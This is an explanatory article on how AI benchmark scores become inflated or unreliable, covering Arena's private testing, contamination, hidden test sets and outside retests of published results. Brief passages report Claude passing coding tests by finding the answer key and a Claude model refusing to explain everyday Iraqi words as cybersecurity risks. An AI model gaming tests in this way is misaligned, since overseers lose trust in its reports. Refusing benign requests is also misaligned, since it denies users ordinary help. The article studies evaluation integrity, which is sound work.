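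A retired model's score can also become outdated without luck playing a part, because Arena's users change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian but was retired early would have too low a score by today's standards. The researchers simulated four models while the mix of tasks shifted, and removing one halfway through changed the final order, including the positions of those that stayed. If retirements break the chains of shared opponents, scores on either side of the break cannot be compared at all. In its reply, Arena did not dispute the figure of 205 and promised to mark retired models explicitly. It now keeps a public list of them.

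### What private testing teaches a developer

A developer that tests privately also sees what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in about 34% of the sampled comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka ever appeared in more than 3.3%.

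Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the official figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The revised paper also counts open-weight models, which brings the share to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena also explained that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it gives the leading companies more data.

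The data is more useful because some prompts repeat from month to month. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

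| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and does not represent Chatbot Arena, where people vote. That is a fair reason not to expect the same gain on the live leaderboard, but rankings on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6% with those from Arena's votes, so some gain there is likely. The MMLU scores suggest that the models got better at producing answers that a particular audience prefers without becoming more capable in general.

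New votes come from the same audience, so a model tuned to that audience will keep its lead however long voting continues. A retest can show that the lead was specific to Arena only if it uses different people or tasks.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena's ranking in second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they did not find it as good as models ranked below it. The ranked version turned out to be "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was different from the one Meta had released for download.

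In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. It added that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers." Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for others to examine, and said it would test the downloadable version and update its policies.

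Arena has defended its system by saying that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, which stops them from simply reporting their highest private result. The safeguard failed in this case because the published score belonged to a version that the public did not have. More votes would only have measured that experimental version more precisely, so Arena had to test the released model instead.

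The discovery depended on people being able to run the model Meta released and find it disappointing. Outsiders have a harder time noticing such a substitution when a company offers a model only through its own service. The case does not establish that Meta meant to deceive anyone, because the submitted model had "Experimental" in its name and Arena described the dispute as being about how to interpret its policy.

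### Arena's re-evaluation rules

The newest edition of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets conditions under which a model loses its place on the leaderboard until Arena has tested it again. Few leaderboards have such conditions. The most detailed ones apply when a provider makes a model available on Arena before its general release. The provider must publicly promise general access within two weeks of the score's publication. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and keep the model accessible for at least 30 days. If the provider misses the deadline, releases a different model or cuts off access early, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it.

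These rules trigger re-evaluation and carry a penalty. An entry like the experimental Maverick would now breach a written confirmation, and the developer would lose its rank instead of keeping it during the dispute. Arena has also tightened the rules during 2026. The April edition, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a provider choose the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation) for its entry. The newest edition drops that permission and requires global access.

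Arena will not pause or stop a test of a model that is already public, and it always publishes the score, so a developer cannot withdraw such a model because the early votes look bad. If some of the votes date from before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". In 2025 it promised to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but does not give a number.

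Developers can still test many unreleased variants under anonymous labels, with no fixed limit, and withdraw any of them in the middle of a test. Arena sends the results to the developer privately and removes the models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It argues that private tests help developers find the version people like best, and the researchers accept that there are valid reasons for such tests. But publishing the number of variants behind each released model would not interfere with that purpose, and it would let readers discount the scores without having to guess by how much.

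The policy requires the written confirmation for early releases on Arena, but not for a model that a developer tests anonymously and then launches through its own service. It also doesn't specify how Arena would find out that two versions differ. Nor does it require retesting after later changes, so a provider could retune a model two months after launch without having it tested again.

### Leads too small to establish anything

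Neighbouring ranks are often uncertain even without private testing. Arena says it has always published confidence intervals and shown the ties they imply, but readers tend to look at the order. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) simulated redrawing the prompts behind a leaderboard of open models. The reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The study found the same kind of instability in a simulated Chatbot Arena.

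Yang and Chen add hidden selection to this problem. They draw a "sensitivity curve" for each published lead. For a given minimum correlation between variants, the curve shows the largest number of private tries at which the lead would still be evidence that the developer has a better model than its rival.

A developer that tests a single model needs a lead of about 1.64 standard errors to meet the usual statistical standard, but one that picks the best of 27 variants whose scores correlate at 0.56 needs about 2.68. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks, the first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors. That is enough if the developer tested only that model, but not if it picked the best of 27. When Yang and Chen also allow for uncertainty in the quantities they had to estimate, the lead is large enough only if the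 developer tested no more than eight variants with that correlation.

Of 394 leaderboard comparisons between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 had leads too small to meet the standard for a single try. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, which is practically no evidence that the higher-ranked model is better. Those 391 leads lack support even if no provider tested privately, so private testing matters only for the other three. If each of the three leading models had been the best of 27 variants, two of the leads would lose their support. In the third comparison, the two models' scores were too closely correlated for the main method to give an answer at the assumed correlation, but the lead passed a stricter correction.

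None of this is evidence that any developer on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested models in secret, since a developer that submits its only model will often score a fraction of a standard error above the next one. Yang and Chen explicitly make no claim about whether any provider ran hidden tests. They took the number 27 as a reference point from Arena, a separate leaderboard that scores models differently. Public records for the Open LLM Leaderboard show that 68% of organisations submitted at least two models, but those submissions were visible to everyone. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask each developer for the number of its private candidates and a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any scores.

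### A leaderboard that reran every model

Mizan, a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi public life, keeps old results on record when new runs replace them. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) reports tests of 27 systems on 190 automatically marked questions. Each published result is a dated record that nobody overwrites, with a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check whether anyone has altered the score.

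The operators had to use these rules almost immediately. Charts of the first results showed that two models had scored near zero on one half of the test and normally on the other. One had done worse than random guessing, which suggested a technical fault. The operators publicly retracted both runs, kept them on record with their certificates marked as revoked, and retested both models.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily improved the testing software and reran all 27 systems. Retesting only the models with suspiciously low scores would have biased the leaderboard upwards. Overall scores moved by 0.5 points on average and by about 1.2 at most. The two leaders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, swapped places, with both scoring 90.9 after the rerun. The rerun therefore confirmed nearly every score, but it also showed that the gap between the top two was too small to rank them.

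Repeated runs also confirmed one strange result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a perfect score in standard Arabic but did much worse than its sibling models on Iraqi dialect, because it refused to explain a few everyday words, such as the Iraqi for "now" and "good". Its safeguards had classified the questions as harmful cybersecurity content. It refused the same questions in all three runs, so the operators kept the low score and reported the refusals separately.

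Mizan is much smaller than Arena, and rerunning 190 questions takes far less work than collecting thousands of human votes for every model. Its operators decide which results to publish, so they could in principle withhold one. Both researchers also belong to the national team that is building Iraq's language model. The close agreement between the two rounds shows only that the scores are stable on these questions. Because the questions are all public, the rerun does not rule out contamination.

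## What happens to scores when the test questions are new or hidden

To rule out contamination, a tester has to write new questions or use ones that developers have never seen. In late 2026, researchers gave two recent Chinese models 89 software tasks from a known benchmark, and then slightly altered versions of the same tasks (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Scores also dropped in older experiments with new questions, but in the best-known one the models had probably gained little from familiarity with the test.

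### What a drop can mean

The most obvious cause of a score drop is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes training small models on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics benchmark. It estimates that including a single copy gave a model lower error than unlimited training on clean text would. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

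A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions. It might train the model on similar questions it has generated, or keep whichever methods raise the score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that this happens even when developers act in good faith, because over time they favor techniques that do well on popular benchmarks.

The third possibility is that the new questions are harder, in which case the old score was fine. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate these causes with a simple identity. Let $A_S$ be a model's accuracy on the old questions and $A_{S'}$ its accuracy on the new ones. Let $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ be the accuracies it would have on endless supplies of questions like the old and like the new. Then

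$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

Only the first bracket is inflation, which is what the model gained from those particular old questions through contamination, tuning or luck. The second bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the third is the luck of which new questions ended up in the test. An experiment on one model measures only their total, so researchers need another comparison to separate the three.

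### Rebuilt tests of images and school mathematics

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues made new test sets by following the original methods as closely as they could, drawing pictures from the same sources and using the original labelling instructions. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested many models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way.

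The newest models lost the least, although they came after the most rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if tuning had caused the drop. On ImageNet, the new score was roughly 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking barely changed, although the models that had ranked first and fourth, at 82.9% and 82.5%, tied at 72.2% on the new test. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely explanation for the drop.

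The newest models' scores drop less partly because the drops are measured in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its errors, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, which nearly doubled them. The stable ranking is better evidence because it does not depend on how the drops are measured.

The equivalent experiment for language models had a different outcome. GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new set of similar problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. They started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 after discarding those that a second solver answered differently, those that failed a quality audit, and some whose answers were too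 large to match GSM8K's.

Zhang and colleagues put most of their effort into showing that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. The researchers also tested two language models whose training data dated from before 2021, and so before GSM8K, and the models scored about the same on both sets.

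When new problems are as difficult as GSM8K's, a lower score on them suggests contamination or tuning to the benchmark. The largest drops were about 8 points, and nearly every Phi and Mistral model, whatever its size, did worse on the new problems. The frontier models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised them. But this relationship explained only about a third of the variation in the models' ranks, so memorisation does not fully explain the drops.

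Even the inflated scores reflected real ability. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a capable enough model can solve new school problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

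### Altered tasks and recited answers in 2026

The 89 software tasks come from DeepSWE, a benchmark designed to resist contamination. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, the company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public software projects used in the tasks. The researchers Lo and Lo then built MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updating the solutions and tests to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

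The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* are unlikely to be chance. Treating the two sets of tasks as unrelated and counting repeated attempts at a task as one gives standard errors of about 7 and 6 points, and pairing each task with its altered version should make them smaller. It is harder to rule out that the altered tasks are simply more difficult, since that could also make both models fall by similar amounts. A lowercase filename adds very little difficulty, but a rewritten starting point might add a lot. Measuring how long people take to solve the tasks, or testing a model whose training data predates DeepSWE, would help settle this, as similar checks did for GSM1k.

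Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, provides more specific evidence. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions don't specify a range for each voice, but a hidden test checks all four ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four. The model could have guessed them in this one example, since music textbooks print typical ranges, but an AI judge found hidden rules of this sort in its work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In an earlier experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, and K3.1 kept applying the original rule. A model that had only guessed the rule would have had no reason to follow it over the instructions.

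*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes tests of base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If it then produced another complete question from the same test, with the correct answer, they counted that question as leaked. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a typo in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. The researchers then rescored all four models on 20 benchmarks and gave no credit for leaked questions.

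| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first to last when the questions a model recited are counted as wrong, but the lower scores are not estimates of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. That means it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite (17.2 out of 19.9 percentage points). If those questions are as hard as the rest and ERNIE had not trained on them, memorisation added about 5 points to its original score. But it may well have trained on questions that it did not happen to recite, and only testing it on new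 questions could show how much that helped.

Rewording old questions is a check that takes less work. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average when researchers reworded 100 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, to refer to things indirectly. The six models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. The drop reached 19.8 points in law and ethics, where the same researchers had found the most contamination. Indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand, so memorisation probably doesn't account for the full 7 points.

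### ARC Prize's three sets

Writing a new test for every model is expensive, so some organisers keep a stock of hidden questions instead. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest version, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game. Of its 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models through their makers' programming interfaces, which creates some risk of a leak. It reserves the other 55 for its prize competition and shares them with very few partners.

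The foundation never reports public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% either way.

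Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that models are now overfitted to the earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even though the scoring tasks are private. Those tasks are grids in which each number stands for a colour. The foundation's prompt never mentioned colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. It must have learned the code from public ARC material. A developer can also have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, perhaps millions of times, until little in the hidden puzzles is new to it. Chollet and colleagues cannot tell how much the overfitting raised scores or whether it was deliberate.

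Whether such a score is inflated depends on the claim. A model that has practised on a million grid puzzles is good at grid puzzles, and a hidden set of them measures that skill correctly. The score becomes misleading when someone presents it as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems. The foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games deliberately different from its public ones, and harder. This makes the second bracket in Recht and colleagues' identity large, so the gap between a public and a private score does not measure contamination.

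### Questions newer than the model

The organisers of a dynamic benchmark rely on dates instead of secrecy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the method used by LiveCodeBench, whose organisers continually collect new problems from three programming-contest sites and record when each one appeared. They look up when a model's training data ends and score the model on later problems. The dates can also be used to check older claims. If a model does well on problems up to its cut-off and suddenly worse on those after it, contamination is the likely reason, provided that other models' scores do not drop in the same month.

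LiveBench applies the idea more widely, drawing questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, before the problems and solutions can enter much training data.

A new competition provides only a small sample of problems. At an accuracy of 80%, a score on a 30-problem exam has a standard error of about 7 points, so it can reveal a badly inflated score but cannot rank the top models. Difficulty also varies between competitions. A drop in scores from last year's exam to this year's means little unless older models are also tested on this year's exam, and their providers may have withdrawn them by then. New problems can also be similar enough to old ones for a model to reuse a memorized solution.

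### The same easy questions, many times

Google DeepMind's new benchmark tests whether models that can answer a question do so every time. It contains 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the benchmark and scored them in several ways. The usual score is the share of single attempts that succeed. The strictest gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly on every one of four tries.

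The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires all sixteen attempts at a prompt to be correct. If a model had a 97% chance on each attempt and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right only $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%, of the time. The actual average is much higher, so the errors cluster in particular prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

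The single-attempt scores are accurate as averages, but a customer who reads 97% as "it can do this" would rely on an inflated claim. Some cheaper models looked nearly perfect when one success in four tries was enough, but failed most families when every answer had to be right. Across the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Google's benchmark with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The benchmark therefore did not favour Google's model, but how Google's researchers chose the questions may have affected the order. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it. Two of those models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share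 their predecessors' weaknesses, this will have made the test slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. Google has published about 20% of the prompts and is keeping the rest hidden.

### How a hidden test wears out

Hidden questions also leak through the scores themselves. Suppose an organiser has 500 secret yes-or-no questions and reports an exact score for every submission. A developer with no ability at all sends in random answers. Some submissions will score a little above 50% and some a little below, and the developer reverses every answer in the low ones. Each set of answers is now about 51.8% correct on average. The developer then takes a majority vote on each question. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the vote gets roughly

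$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

of the answers right, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 64% after 100 submissions and 76% after 400. On new questions the same method would score 50%. The developer has never seen a question and has learned nothing except how to pass this test.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt helped to develop two defences. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed the first in *The Ladder*. The organiser picks a step size $\eta$, say 3 points, and keeps track of the best score it has published. If a submission beats that score by more than $\eta$, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the developer learns only that the submission did not beat that score by more than $\eta$.

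This works because the published score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times. A developer's later submissions can depend on the hidden questions only through the record of which attempts counted as improvements and by how much. With $k$ submissions there are at most about $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$ possible records. For the score to be reliable whichever of them occurs, it needs an allowance for error of about $\sqrt{\ln(k/\eta)/(\eta n)}$. Rounding adds another $\eta$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two gives a total error of roughly

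$$\left(\frac{\ln (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The guaranteed bound on the error in scores now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, but the test must be very large for the bound to be useful. With 1,000 submissions, the bound is about 30 points for a test of 500 questions and falls to about 3 points only with a million questions. Organisers of small tests can still use the rule, because it hides the small score changes that the majority-vote trick depends on.

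*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) assumes that the developer has its own practice questions. Whenever the developer requests a score, the organiser compares its results on the practice questions and the hidden ones. If the two agree to within a threshold, to which the organiser adds random noise, the developer receives its practice score and learns almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more, the developer has overfitted to its practice questions. The organiser then returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser retires the hidden set. The set can therefore last for a very large number of requests unless the developer overfits often, which uses up the budget quickly.

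ARC Prize uses a simpler safeguard. In its 2025 competition, it scored the running leaderboard on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and the final results on 120 other tasks. Tuning to the leaderboard could raise a team's final score only to the extent that the final tasks resembled the leaderboard tasks.

The stable ranking on ImageNet suggests that ordinary research makes a test unreliable far more slowly than in these worst cases. Most submissions are honest attempts to build a better model, and they tend to resemble one another, so their scores reveal less about the test than the scores of random answers chosen to probe it. ImageNet may be a poor guide to language models, though, because their developers can now generate practice tasks on a scale that image researchers in the 2010s could not.

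### Two benchmarks that their makers revised

Benchmark makers sometimes re-examine their own tests. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, as a repaired version of an earlier benchmark. The top score on it rose 13 times in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has a public set, a held-out set and a set from private commercial software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but other testers continued, and by September the top entry on one leaderboard had reached 97.00%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

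Models can get the answers to such tasks during the test as well as from contaminated training data. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve's audit of existing coding benchmarks caught Claude passing some tests by finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, should prevent this because its agents have no internet access and its solutions are not in the public projects. Datacurve does, however, benefit from any doubt about competing benchmarks.

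OpenAI had a good reason to stop using the test, and did so even though models were still setting records on it. But the old scores remain in years of launch announcements, and nobody has worked out what they would have been without contamination. A developer that moves to a new benchmark never has to correct its results on the old one.

FrontierMath shows that a hidden test can also make models look worse than they are. Epoch AI built it from difficult mathematics problems written by experts and left most of them unpublished to avoid contamination. A 2026 audit by Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, and models' scores rose after the corrections. Such errors are harder to find in a hidden test because only its keeper can check the answers. Published tests can contain many errors too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports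 that the research organisation FutureHouse found faulty answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in that exam. The exam's makers had asked reviewers to spend only a few minutes on each question.

### Who keeps the questions

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose this until around the time OpenAI announced a high score on it for its model o3, in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI withheld the solutions to about 50 of them.

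No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a funder with access could benefit without training on the problems, for example by choosing between model variants based on their scores. Outsiders cannot inspect the test to rule this out. Comparing a model's score on the withheld problems with its score on the rest would help, but if it solves 25% of the 50 withheld problems, the standard error of that score is about 6 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a large advantage.

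Even a group that keeps a hidden test set and has no ties to a developer usually has to show the developer the questions. Zhang and colleagues could test commercial models on GSM1k only by sending the problems to the companies' servers, and they assumed that the companies would not train on them. As a precaution, they held back some finished problems. Each retest of this kind makes the questions a little less secret, which is a real argument against frequent retesting.

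A pilot by Google and several partners in August 2026 removed this drawback for one model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the developer's model processes the evaluator's prompts inside a locked-down section of a cloud computer, which gives each side cryptographic proof that the other cannot look in. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute used this setup to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts. Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. An earlier trial, by Anthropic and the British AI safety institute in 2024, had used only public material and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

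If the method becomes routine, testers could reuse a hidden set many times without exposing its questions. Each score a developer received would still leak information about the set, so testers would also need something like the Ladder. Developers could not challenge faulty questions, and outsiders would still have to trust the testers to write good ones and to publish results that their funders dislike.

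## Published results that outsiders tested again

Most retests by outsiders are less controlled than these experiments. A company announces a score and releases a product months later, and then somebody runs the benchmark on it. By then the model, the computing budget and sometimes the questions have changed, so the second score is rarely a reliable check on the first.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

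In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model before releasing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles with six samples (separate attempts) per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize ran the o3 test itself on 100 hidden tasks. It disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

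After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
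| Released model, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | Not ranked |

ARC Prize called the preview's six-sample run "low compute", which is not the same as the released model's low effort setting. Still, that run beat the released model's medium setting by 23 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

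ARC Prize lists five differences, based on what OpenAI told it. The released o3 is a different model. It handles images as well as text and has less computing power available when it answers. OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC-AGI, though it probably saw some of the public puzzles. OpenAI also tuned it for chat and other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model is smaller.

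The December scores were genuine measurements of the preview, but many readers took from them the inflated claim that customers would soon have a model this good at the puzzles. On the day of the release, ARC Prize added a notice to its December post saying that the released model differed from the preview. How much each difference contributed to the gap in scores is still unknown. Testing a preview without the puzzle training, or a released model with the preview's computing budget, would have helped to separate their effects, but outsiders could buy neither.

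At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, but counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. The 82% would have been a flattering score, but ARC Prize refused to rank the run because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the missing tasks tended to be harder. At medium effort, ARC Prize counted the seven missing answers as wrong, so the 53% score could have risen to at most 60% if o3 had answered every task.

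These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version on which the released o3 scored below 3%.

### o3 on FrontierMath

At the same December launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, while other models solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025).

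Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (or harness) or more computing. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The different problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set contained the earlier one and o3 had failed every added problem, it would still have scored 15.5%.

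Epoch AI's number may have been too low. In November 2025, it raised the amount of text a model could use per problem tenfold because models kept reaching the limit, and it retested some recent high-scoring models. It had tested o3 in April, before that change. A similar gap had appeared with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI got 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI on that case: "We lack full insight into their methods."

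A third group could have helped to settle the matter, but only with permission from OpenAI, whose score was in question. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but may not share the problems without OpenAI's written consent.

Both o3 scores also predate the benchmark's June 2026 correction, which raised scores but left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). o3's 10% and 25% are therefore not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of the revised test, although GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at mathematics.

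### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as the best open model in the world. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the downloadable model and found that it did worse than the original Llama model. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong, and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. The private version scored better, but the testers could not confirm which model was answering them.

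A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data, published a post-mortem with code for repeating the tests. Chaudhary had found a bug in the original scoring code, and fixing it lowered the score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, from about 79% to about 70%. Several other scores stayed close to the announced ones. Even with the post-mortem, outsiders could not check what the private service had been running in September. Testers had caught the discrepancy within days because anyone could download the weights, whereas with o3 they had to wait four months for a model to test.

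### Soofi S and the GPQA questions

A consortium of German research institutions released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, in the summer of 2026. Its published results included a score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Soon after the release, people looking through the model's training data noticed rephrased GPQA test questions, some machine-translated into German. The developers checked and confirmed that the questions were there.

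The revised edition of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains how this happened. The developers' software collected training questions from 25 benchmarks by looking for files labelled "train". GPQA has no training questions, but its only file is labelled "train" by default, so the software collected it. The developers call this an explanation and "not an excuse", since checking the file was their job. An audit then found the same problem with three more benchmarks, but the developers had not reported scores on any of them.

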